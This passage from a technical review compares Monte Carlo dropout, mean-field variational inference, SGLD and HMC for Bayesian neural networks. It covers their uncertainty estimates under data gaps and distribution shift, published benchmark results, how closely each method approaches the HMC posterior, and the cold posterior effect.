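The shallow mean-field network never selected an example from the clusters nearest the origin, which lie between the others. The dropout network kept selecting examples from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its variance there did not fall.

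### A gap in one dimension

A more recent test gave similar results for dropout. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted models to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from the sum of a sine wave and a random quadratic curve. The points lay between −1.3 and 1.3, with none between −0.5 and 0.5. The dropout network had two hidden layers, each with 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared it with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian network sampled by NUTS, a version of HMC that sets its trajectory lengths automatically.

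The spread of predictions from the Gaussian process and the NUTS network grew in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's spread was nearly constant across all inputs, regardless of the number of points. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 widened dropout's spread by about the same amount everywhere. The dropout variance formula helps explain this, since it doesn't depend on how many examples are nearby.

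Pooling predictions from dropout networks trained with different random seeds restored the growth in spread away from the training data. The networks' predictions were similar near the data and differed elsewhere. Training without dropout brought the pooled predictions even closer to those of the Bayesian references, so the growth came from differences between training runs, not from the dropout masks.

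The test covers only one dropout rate, and the two networks used different activation functions (ReLU for dropout, tanh for NUTS). Djupskås and colleagues say rejecting the method would take further experiments. The dropout network had two hidden layers, so Foong and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out a wider spread in the gap.

A classifier's behaviour is also hard to predict from a regression test. Suppose a two-class network has a logit of −4 at one cluster and 4 at another, with a standard deviation of 0.5 everywhere. The standard deviation of the probability is then about 0.009 at each cluster and 0.125 halfway between them, where the logit is 0. The spread is larger in the gap only because the sigmoid is steeper there, and it would be just as large if the gap were full of training examples. If both clusters belong to the same class and the logit stays at 4, the spread in the gap remains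 0.009. Results from one-dimensional tests may also not carry over to inputs with many features, since few new images lie between training images the way points on a line do.

### Far from the data

Far outside the training set, the logits can vary widely while the probabilities hardly vary. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by ten multiplies every activation and every logit by ten. Biases matter less as the input grows, so ReLU networks with biases behave much the same way far from the data. The mean m and standard deviation s of a logit then grow in a fixed ratio.

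The softmax pushes each draw's probabilities towards 0 or 1, depending on which logit is largest in that draw. For two classes and a Gaussian logit, the average probability approaches Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve. If m equals s, the average levels off at 0.84 and the standard deviation across draws at 0.37, so the draws clearly disagree. In the earlier dropout example, however, a hundred units each contributed 0.04 to a logit of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.4. At ten times the distance, the logit is 40 with a standard deviation of 4, but the spread of the probability has fallen from about 0.007 to practically zero.

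In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) prove a related result for networks with bounded weights. As one input feature grows, each draw's predicted class eventually stops changing, provided its top logit is clearly larger than the others. The draws can still predict different classes, but only if their weights favour different ones.

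Gillis and Trappenberg list a 2020 method by Kristiadi and others as a remedy for this overconfidence. The method gives only the last layer's weights a Gaussian distribution, which is enough to keep m/s finite and stop the average from reaching 1. How much it helps depends on the width of that Gaussian.

Another option is to look at the logits directly. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested how well different measures tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They trained a Bayes by Backprop network on 5,000 handwritten digits and took 500 draws for each image. Each measure's score is the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the unfamiliar images were pictures of clothing, the largest logit, after averaging the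 logits over the draws, scored 0.98, compared with 0.94 for mutual information and 0.79 for the entropy of an ordinary network.

Logits did not always have the advantage. With only 500 training digits, mutual information detected printed letters better (0.85 against 0.79). The largest average logit also doesn't measure spread, so its success doesn't show that the draws disagreed more.

Mutual information did much worse when Raina and Schmah trained a larger network on 5,000 small colour photographs, with a prior centred on weights from earlier training. It scored 0.61 for images of places and 0.56 for textures, whereas predictive entropy scored 0.93 and 0.97. An ordinary fine-tuned network had nearly the same entropy scores (0.92 and 0.96). In this case, disagreement between draws was little better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images, and nearly all of the detection came from the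 entropy of the averaged prediction.

### Shifted inputs in practice

Gal and Ghahramani rotated a single digit, while Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied increasing rotations and shifts to a whole test set. Their variational network had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but the best Brier score on strongly rotated or shifted ones, because its lower confidence made it confidently wrong less often. On images of letters, most of the other methods, including dropout, made confident predictions.

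They also corrupted photographs in 16 ways at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the corruption increased. Dropout generally held up better than temperature scaling, which divides an ordinary network's logits by a constant chosen on validation data. Ensembles of separately trained networks held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) found a similar order. Networks trained on four-fifths of a set of about 35,000 retinal photographs had to detect eye disease and refer the most uncertain cases to a doctor. On photographs similar to the training set, dropout and mean-field networks became more accurate on the remaining cases as they referred more. Both did worse on photographs taken in India with different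 equipment, while an ensemble of dropout networks remained the best method. Filos and colleagues ranked cases by predictive entropy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the spread between draws.

Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, do report mutual information, and they include SGLD, though not dropout. Their networks classified four-second stretches of brain and muscle recordings from mice as wakefulness or one of two sleep stages. After training on normal mice from one laboratory, the networks had to handle narcoleptic mice, mice from other laboratories, and rats. The table shows the average predictive entropy in nats, the score for detecting shifted recordings by mutual information, and the average negative log probability of the correct label:

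| Network | Method | Entropy, familiar | Entropy, shifted | Detection | Loss, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep | Single network | 0.168 | 0.224 | – | 0.481 |
| U-Sleep | Mean-field | 0.366 | 0.497 | 0.65 | 0.415 |
| U-Sleep | SGLD | 0.231 | 0.361 | 0.77 | 0.362 |
| U-Sleep | Ensemble of ten | 0.178 | 0.319 | 0.80 | 0.299 |
| CNN-GRU | Single network | 0.123 | 0.235 | – | 0.423 |
| CNN-GRU | Mean-field | 0.244 | 0.340 | 0.69 | 0.390 |
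| CNN-GRU | SGLD | 0.151 | 0.263 | 0.79 | 0.375 |
| CNN-GRU | Ensemble of ten | 0.135 | 0.276 | 0.83 | 0.347 |

The mean-field networks were the least certain on both shifted and familiar recordings, so their disagreement separated the two poorly. With U-Sleep, it did worse than the entropy of a single network's predictions, which scored 0.72. SGLD's disagreement separated the recordings better, and the ensemble's disagreement did better still.

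These results are only weak evidence about the posterior that SGLD is meant to sample. Sørensen and colleagues don't claim that their chains converged. They started each chain at a trained network and used a constant step of 0.1/N, the largest of five values they tried. In the earlier worked case, minibatch noise caused almost all of the variance at a step of this size. Last-layer Laplace, the same kind of method as Kristiadi's, matched the single network's loss to three decimal places. One likely reason is that over three million training labels left hardly any uncertainty in the last layer.

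In *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies*, Mohan and Scaife (2025) used an energy score, calculated from the logits, to look for two kinds of shift from images of radio galaxies. HMC was the most reliable, although sampling took seven days, compared with 25 minutes of training for IVON. IVON easily recognised optical photographs of galaxies as unfamiliar, but could not reliably pick out radio images from another telescope. Bayes by Backprop did better on the second task. IVON had the best calibration on familiar images, so good calibration there did not guarantee good detection. Mohan and Scaife suggest that the optimiser favours a different kind of solution. They set IVON's λ to ten times the number of examples, which reduces the weight noise and may also have contributed to the poor detection.

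### When the exact posterior does worse

Accurate sampling can make predictions on corrupted inputs much less accurate. Izmailov and colleagues report that a 20-layer network sampled by HMC was over five percentage points more accurate than a single trained network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. But on heavily pixelated versions, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

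They explain the failure with the corner pixels of MNIST digits, which are black in every training image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it doesn't affect the likelihood, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Ordinary training with weight decay moves the weight to zero. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, a network trained this way ignores them, but each network drawn from the posterior multiplies them by random weights. With a prior variance of 0.01, a hundred corner pixels that rise from 0 to 1 add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the input of every unit in the first hidden layer.

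The same happens whenever a weighted sum of the input features is constant across the training data. In a convolutional network, this linear dependence has to hold within the small patches that the filters cover. Noise usually breaks such dependences, while shifting an image leaves its patches mostly unchanged. This is consistent with which corruptions hurt the Bayesian networks most.

Mean-field networks suffer less because of their errors. Suppose two pixels are always equal, so the data constrain only the sum of their weights. With a prior variance of 1 and a curvature of 99 for each weight, the exact posterior variance is still 1 in the direction where one weight rises and the other falls. Mean-field inference gives each weight a variance of 0.01, and therefore the same small variance in that direction. It gets no such protection from a pixel that is always black, where it too leaves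 the weight at its prior. On MNIST, Izmailov and colleagues measured these accuracies for a fully connected network:

| Test images | Single network | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

Weight decay protects dropout by shrinking unused weights and their noise together. A short SGLD run that starts from a trained network should be partly protected too. In the earlier example, an unconstrained weight that starts at zero would have only about 18% of its prior variance after 100 epochs.

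The wide spread of the exact posterior is correct given its prior. The training data contain no information about how corner pixels affect the label, so this effect varies widely between draws. The problem is the usual Gaussian prior, which treats a large effect as plausible, although a person would expect those pixels not to matter.

Izmailov and colleagues therefore change the prior. Their EmpCov prior gives the first-layer weights the covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. In directions where the inputs never vary, the weights have a variance of only ε. For a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised HMC's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. It did not help much with fog or changed brightness, which shift the average pixel value. Such a shift changes a filter's output by the shift times the sum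 of the filter's weights, so a second prior, SumFilter, favours sums close to zero. SumFilter substantially improved accuracy on both corruptions. Even with EmpCov, the Bayesian network was less accurate than a single network on CIFAR-10 photographs with altered contrast.

EmpCov also has a drawback for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It makes the draws' predictions similar by making them all nearly insensitive to directions that the training data never covered. That is useful if the corners of an image contain only noise, but if they contain part of an unfamiliar object, the draws would hardly respond to it.

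## Which method does best on shared tasks, and which comes closest to the true posterior?

The ranking of the three methods on ordinary test sets depends on the network and the tuning. In experiments that use HMC as a reference, SGLD is usually closer to the posterior than mean-field inference or dropout. A method can predict well and still be far from the posterior, so the two rankings can differ.

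### One network, several methods

Antorán, Liu and colleagues, in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, an undated Cambridge poster, compared all three methods on MNIST. Every network had two hidden layers of 1,200 ReLU units, and the Bayesian ones averaged 100 draws. The log-likelihood adds up the log probability of the correct digit over the 10,000 test images, and the loss is the same quantity per image with its sign reversed:

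| Method | Log-likelihood | Loss per image | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | −435 | 0.044 | 1.37% |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | −497 | 0.050 | 1.53% |
| Single ordinary network | −573 | 0.057 | 1.58% |
| Preconditioned SGLD | −661 | 0.066 | 1.76% |
| SGLD | −828 | 0.083 | 1.76% |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | −1,008 | 0.101 | 2.38% |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | −1,100 | 0.110 | 2.60% |

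Of the three methods, only dropout beat a single ordinary network. On rotated digits, however, Antorán and colleagues preferred the uncertainty estimates from the SGLD variants. They attribute this advantage to a less localised approximation of the posterior, whose draws explain the training data in different ways.

Dropout can do better on likelihood but worse on spread because the log-likelihood depends only on the average probability that the draws give the correct label. If two draws both give the correct digit a probability of 0.95, the loss is 0.051. The loss is the same if one draw gives 0.99 and the other 0.91, although the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.04.

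Varied draws can lower the score on familiar images, although the uncertainty they add is appropriate for a digit turned on its side. If one method gives the correct digit an average probability of 0.99 on every test image and another gives 0.95, their log-likelihoods differ by 412. The gap between dropout and SGLD was 393, so slightly more uncertainty about easy digits, together with SGLD's 39 additional errors, could account for most of it.

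The evidence for SGLD's better spread is weak. Antorán and colleagues judged it from curves of entropy against rotation angle, without a numerical score or a reference posterior. They conclude that no method is clearly best.

The result for Bayes by Backprop probably reflects tuning more than the method. With layers of the same size and a mixture prior, Blundell and colleagues got an error a full point lower than the Cambridge figure, while their dropout network did almost exactly as well as the Cambridge one. Antorán and colleagues say that Bayes by Backprop underfitted MNIST and that its settings were hard to optimise.

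Unequal training has also made dropout look worse than it is in some comparisons. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, examined a popular set of regression tasks on which many newer methods had reportedly beaten dropout. Researchers had often trained the new methods to convergence but stopped training dropout after a fixed number of iterations. Under equal conditions, dropout matched or beat methods that had been reported as better.

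### URSABench

*URSABench* (2022), a larger benchmark by Vadera, Li and colleagues, gives a more mixed result for dropout and SGLD on problems from MNIST to ImageNet. It does not include Bayes by Backprop or any other mean-field network trained on the variational objective, so it can't be used to rank all three methods.

| Network and images | Loss, SGLD | Loss, dropout | Loss, single network | Accuracy, SGLD | Accuracy, dropout | Accuracy, single network |
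|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 200 units, MNIST | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.275 | 0.208 | 0.274 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1.254 | 1.006 | 1.302 | 73.6% | 78.6% | 73.2% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.138 | 96.3% | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.785 | 80.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |
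| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.962 | 76.8% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

Dropout had the lowest loss with ResNet-50 on both CIFAR sets, and SGLD had the lowest on ImageNet. In the other three rows, the single network did best. SGLD's loss on MNIST was 0.049, compared with 0.083 in the Cambridge results. The networks differ in size, and Vadera and colleagues also searched up to 200 combinations of settings for each method on this task.

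For the photographs they mostly relied on settings from earlier papers, and the ranking there was unstable. In an earlier version of the benchmark, by Vadera, Cobb and colleagues (2020), SGLD had an average loss of 0.524 on the four CIFAR problems, better than dropout's 0.554. In the 2022 version, SGLD's average rose to 0.620 while dropout's stayed the same. The two SGLD averages therefore differed more from each other than either did from dropout's.

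The set-up also limited how much the two methods could differ from an ordinary network. Dropout acted only before the last layer, at a rate of 0.2, or 0.05 on ImageNet. On the photographs, the SGLD chains started from a network already trained with SGD. The prior standard deviation for SGLD was chosen to give good predictions and was 0.16 on MNIST, 0.5 on CIFAR and 0.1 on ImageNet, so even a perfect sampler would have drawn from a different posterior on each task.

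The benchmark also tested whether uncertainty could pick out the images a network got wrong. The score is the chance that a random error is given a higher uncertainty than a random correct prediction. Across the six problems and two methods, mutual information beat the entropy of the averaged prediction once (0.936 to 0.934, for SGLD with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10), tied once and did worse ten times. On ImageNet, mutual information scored 0.829 for SGLD and 0.826 for dropout, while the entropy of the single network scored 0.856. Measuring the disagreement between draws with mutual information added little or nothing for finding errors on familiar kinds of image.

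The methods differed more clearly on a task that penalized some errors more than others. Vadera and colleagues removed 99% of the 3s and 7s from the MNIST training set, retrained the networks, and made the penalty for missing one of these digits 1,000 times that for a false alarm. The total penalty was 5,410 for SGLD, 8,972 for the single network and 15,236 for dropout, even though SGLD and dropout had almost the same loss on the balanced data. The decisions depended on small probabilities for rare classes, which have little influence on the average loss of a balanced test set.

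SGLD took about twice as long to train as dropout and, on the CIFAR problems, about four times as long as the single network. Cyclical SGLD with 50 saved networks had a much lower average CIFAR loss (0.453), but took 18 times as long as the single network. When Vadera and colleagues cut it to nine networks, so that it took no longer than plain SGLD, its loss rose only to 0.484. These times don't include the search for good settings, and Vadera and colleagues acknowledge that leaving it out favours methods with many settings to tune.

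Memory can matter as much as time on small devices. On a circuit board with 8 GB of memory, only 12 of 50 WideResNets saved from stochastic gradient HMC (SGHMC), a relative of SGLD that gives the weights momentum, would fit. Predicting with those 12 took about five times as long as with dropout. Compressing all 50 into one student network removed the delay but raised the CIFAR-10 loss from 0.140 to 0.169. An ordinary network of the same size had a loss of 0.138.

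### When good scores hide a poor posterior

HMC had the highest loss and the lowest accuracy of the methods Vadera and colleagues tried on MNIST, although researchers usually treat it as the reference sampler. This could mean that HMC was poorly tuned, that its prior was unsuitable, or that the posterior itself predicts worse than its approximations. A test score alone can't show which explanation is right.

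Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, using networks small enough for long HMC runs. They compared eight approximate inference methods, including Bayes by Backprop and SGLD, and two that they class as non-Bayesian, dropout and ensembles. Every method used the same network, and those with a prior used a standard normal. They ran each method from 20 starting points and kept the solution with the best validation log-likelihood.

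In one regression task, the inputs lay between −4 and 4, with no training data between −1 and 1. HMC and a variational method called probabilistic backpropagation gave the same mean prediction, but HMC was far less certain in the gap. HMC had the worse test log-likelihood, at −0.42 against −0.25, because the mean happened to be right in the gap, and a prediction that is right by luck scores better the more confident it is. Doubling the standard deviation of a Gaussian prediction centred exactly on the right answer lowers its log-likelihood by 0.69.

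In classification, a variational method that allows some correlations between weights also gave more certain predictions than HMC. On two well-separated clusters of points, the two methods had the same log-likelihood and identical ROC curves, which show how well the probabilities separate the two classes.

Yao and colleagues then designed a regression task in which the prior suited the data, so that HMC's predictions were well calibrated and the usual scores were more informative. Only two of the 82 training inputs lay in the middle third of the range. Coverage is the share of test points that fall inside a method's 95% intervals:

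| Method | Typical error of the mean | Log-likelihood | Coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.85 | −1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
| SGHMC | 1.18 | −1.27 | 86% | 2.62 |
| SGLD | 0.86 | −3.60 | 75% | 1.37 |
| Ensemble | 0.90 | −6.65 | 84% | 1.50 |
| Dropout | 1.45 | −5.99 | 60% | 1.64 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2.33 | −41.12 | 46% | 1.67 |

Of the three methods, SGLD came closest to HMC in error, log-likelihood and coverage. But its intervals were the narrowest in the table, and Yao and colleagues say it drastically underestimated uncertainty. The cause is more likely a chain that explored too little than minibatch noise, which tends to make SGLD's spread too wide. Bayes by Backprop's intervals were almost as wide as HMC's on average but covered fewer than half of the test points, because its mean was often wrong and its intervals were wide in the wrong places.

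Even here the scores were imperfect, since SGHMC had a better log-likelihood than HMC although its intervals were 46% wider. The methods with more flexible variational distributions did no better at matching HMC. Yao and colleagues put this down to a lack of the correlations that those methods can represent. That fits Farquhar and colleagues' observation that some modes of the posterior are close to mean-field, at least in deeper networks.

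*Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) also used small regression and classification experiments to measure the KL divergence between each method's predictions and those of 1,000 HMC samples. Ensembles of separately trained networks consistently came closer to HMC than SGLD, SGHMC or dropout did, and their advantage over dropout was especially large.

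Theory gives a reason to expect less from dropout. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024), a doctoral thesis, points out that neither dropout nor an ensemble directly minimises a divergence from the true posterior, and that neither would recover it even in an infinite limit. SGLD would recover it, given shrinking steps and unlimited time. But ensembles still came closest in these experiments despite sharing dropout's weakness, so a guarantee for an infinitely long run is a poor guide to how close a method gets in a short one.

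### A reference for a modern network

The main evidence from larger networks comes from *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), by Izmailov and others, who ran HMC on a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. HMC gives the weights a random momentum, follows the resulting path in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point. Each path took 70,248 steps, and each step used the whole training set to compute the gradient. They ran three chains, each with 50 burn-in iterations followed by 240 samples. This took more than 60 million passes through the data, spread over 512 specialised processors.

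They compared cheaper methods with HMC in two ways. Agreement is the share of test images for which two averaged predictions have the same most likely class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, averaged over the test images. Predictions of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) agree on the class and have a total variation of 0.1. The top row compares one HMC chain with the other two, which shows how close a method could reasonably get:

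| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

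SGLD was closer to HMC than mean-field inference was, but hardly closer than an ensemble that was not designed to sample the posterior. Dropout was not among the methods tested, so the only direct comparisons of dropout with HMC here are on small problems.

Differences in accuracy explain some of the ranking. A network that is three points less accurate than another must disagree with it on at least 3% of images, regardless of its uncertainty. The mean-field network disagreed with HMC on about 11%, so most of its disagreement had other causes. Izmailov and others also tuned the methods that need less computation for accuracy, and tuning them to match HMC as closely as possible might have produced a different order.

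Both measures use the averaged prediction, which seriously limits what they can show about the spread. A method whose draws all gave exactly HMC's average would have perfect agreement with HMC and zero total variation distance from it, despite having no spread. These results are therefore evidence about the predictive distribution, and only indirectly about whether single draws vary by the right amount.

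Wilson, Lotfi and colleagues (2021) ran a competition in which teams tried to match the HMC reference samples. It drew hundreds of submissions, and the winning entries all approximated several modes of the posterior. Mean-field networks and dropout start from a single trained solution, and a short SGLD chain usually stays near one solution. The competition result suggests that much of these methods' error comes from missing other modes, and it helps explain why ordinary ensembles do so well.

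### Did HMC reach the posterior?

The reference may be inaccurate. Izmailov and others checked their chains with the R̂ statistic, which compares the variation across chains with the variation within them and is close to 1 when the two match. About 91% of the class probabilities on CIFAR-10 had an R̂ below 1.1. Most of the weights also had acceptable R̂ values, but some had very large ones, so the chains were sampling from different distributions in some directions of weight space.

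Lucius Bushnaq, in an online post that opens "This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training", argues that the chains don't cover the posterior. On this view, neural networks generalise well because simple functions correspond to vastly more weight settings than complex ones, so a correct sampler should spend most of its time in the large regions that give simple functions. Bushnaq suspects that the chains instead jumped rapidly between regions and gave the small ones too much influence. Agreement between predictions doesn't show that a chain has weighted the regions correctly.

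The last point is sound, but the rest of Bushnaq's argument has problems. On uncorrupted test images, the HMC networks did better than ordinary networks and even ensembles. Bushnaq starts from the claim that they generalised worse, but the poor results came from corrupted images. Rapid jumping would not cause the suspected bias either. HMC's acceptance test keeps the posterior as the distribution it samples from, so a chain that moved freely would visit each region in proportion to its probability, and the danger is that chains get stuck near where they started.

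Large R̂ values for single weights can also be harmless. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections does not change the network's function, so two chains can disagree about the weights and still represent the same predictions. Comparing chains cannot reveal a region that all three missed. HMC is the best reference available for a network of this size, but a prediction with a total variation of 0.11 from HMC may be at a different distance from the true posterior.

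### Is the posterior worth matching?

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel and others reported that the posterior predicted badly, which would make closeness to it less important. They sampled deep networks with a carefully checked stochastic gradient sampler, and the averaged predictions were systematically worse than those of simpler methods, including ordinary SGD. Cooling the posterior to a temperature below 1 improved the predictions substantially, a result that became known as the cold posterior effect.

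Cooling also narrows the spread. If cold posteriors really are better, a method that matches the standard posterior gives too much spread.

Wenzel and others considered several explanations for the effect. Minibatch noise or the missing acceptance test might have made their sampler inaccurate, they might have averaged too few draws, or the prior might have been poor. Data augmentation, which means training on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of each image, might also have distorted the likelihood. The HMC study used full gradients and an acceptance test, which removed those two possible sources of sampler error, and it trained without augmentation. It found little sign of the effect and attributed it largely to augmentation.

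Augmentation matters because samplers undercount the altered copies. Suppose each photograph has ten altered versions, and each step of the sampler uses one of them at random in place of the original. On average, each version contributes a tenth of its log-likelihood, so all ten together count as one observation. But knowing that a dog is still a dog when mirrored or moved gives more information about the network's weights than one photograph does. Lowering the temperature makes the versions count for more. At a temperature of 0.1, each would count in full, which is too much because the versions overlap, so the best temperature should lie between 0.1 and 1.

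Sommer and Rügamer accept this explanation and add a second, the choice of likelihood. The labels in benchmark datasets are often cleaner than the softmax likelihood assumes. Suppose three people label each photograph and the dataset keeps only those on which they all agree. If the network gives a label probability p, the probability that all three people choose it is p³. A sampler that uses p counts only a third of the evidence, and a likelihood temperature of 1/3 corrects this.

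Both explanations attribute the problem to how people specify the model, not to Bayes' theorem. They also imply that the posterior depends on how the model treats augmentation and label noise. The posterior depends on the prior too. In the HMC study, performance hardly changed between Gaussian, mixture and logistic priors of various widths, whereas Rajpal and colleagues more than halved SGLD's loss on MNIST by switching from a Gaussian to a horseshoe prior.

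If a mean-field network improves when the temperature is lowered, that is weaker evidence about the posterior. In a wide network, the lower temperature may only be offsetting the full KL term's pull towards the prior.

### Has sampling caught up?

In May 2026, Sommer and Rügamer argued that sampling now costs about as much computation as optimisation and usually gives better results. By optimisation they mean variational inference and other methods that fit an approximation, as well as ensembles. Their evidence on large networks comes from three other papers:

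| Network and task | Weights sampled | Measure | Baseline | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Average log probability | −0.30 (ensemble) | −0.26 (pSMILE) |
| | | Accuracy | 90% | 91% |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Average log probability | −0.99 (ensemble) | −0.77 (pSMILE) |
| | | Accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Loss | 0.56 (weight averaging) | 0.31 (SMS-UBU) |
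| | | Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, detecting unfamiliar text | 218 million of 8 billion | Detection score | 0.80 (SGD) | 0.95 (SGHMC) |
| | | Loss on English text | 4.20 | 4.40 |

The samplers in the table are descendants of SGLD, not plain SGLD. The first two rows come from Sommer and colleagues, whose pSMILE moves the weights at constant speed and injects no noise. The SMS-UBU figures come from Paulin and others (2025). SMS-UBU is a Langevin method with momentum that goes through the minibatches forwards and then backwards. The Llama figures come from Duffield and others (2025). The table is therefore evidence for these descendants, but it doesn't show that SGLD itself outperforms dropout or Bayes by Backprop.

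On the first two problems, cyclical SGLD did nearly as well as pSMILE, so better results don't always require a new sampler. In these runs, both methods start several chains from trained networks and collect many draws from each, while an ensemble keeps one network per starting point. Part of the gain may come from averaging more networks.

The baselines also differ between rows. Weight averaging, which averages the weights from late in a training run, usually produces one network, so it is easier to beat than an ensemble. For Llama 3, the sampler was better at detecting unfamiliar text but worse at predicting English, where the loss rose from 4.20 to 4.40, making perplexity about 22% higher. Sommer and Rügamer overlook this result when they say that sampling consistently matches or beats strong baselines. They report that pSMILE also beat variational inference and Laplace approximations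 on the ResNet-18 problem.

Their claim about computing time applies only once each chain has a good starting point. From there, they say, sampling takes roughly as long as the training that produced that point, while older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. Each chain therefore takes about twice as long as ordinary training in total. They tested a network of three hidden layers with 16 units each on a small regression problem. An ensemble needed 35 members to match the predictions from a single chain, and took longer to train. But the chain produced 1,000 networks, so each of its predictions took about 29 times as many forward passes as one from the ensemble.

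Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network within a realistic budget, and that sampling therefore "remains an approximate method". They defend it by arguing that a flexible approximation predicts better than a rigid one. That is a reasonable argument for using samplers, but it relies on the kind of score that Yao and colleagues found misleading about the posterior. None of the figures in the table measures distance from a reference posterior.

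They also admit that stochastic gradient samplers are very sensitive to settings such as step size and batch size, and that there is little published guidance on choosing them. SGLD's varying results in URSABench are an example. Sommer and Rügamer call for large studies of tuning and open reports of failures. These would make it easier to check claims that methods were compared using equal compute, since the search for settings also uses compute.

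The strongest evidence for variational methods over sampling is that they have been used on larger models. Shen and colleagues used IVON to train a GPT-2 model from scratch with more than three times as many weights as the largest number sampled in Sommer and Rügamer's table, where the sampler also had the benefit of a pretrained model. Sommer and Rügamer reply that sampling a small part of a large model, such as its adapters, is often enough. They leave open whether uncertainty about the weights helps much when a language model writes free text.
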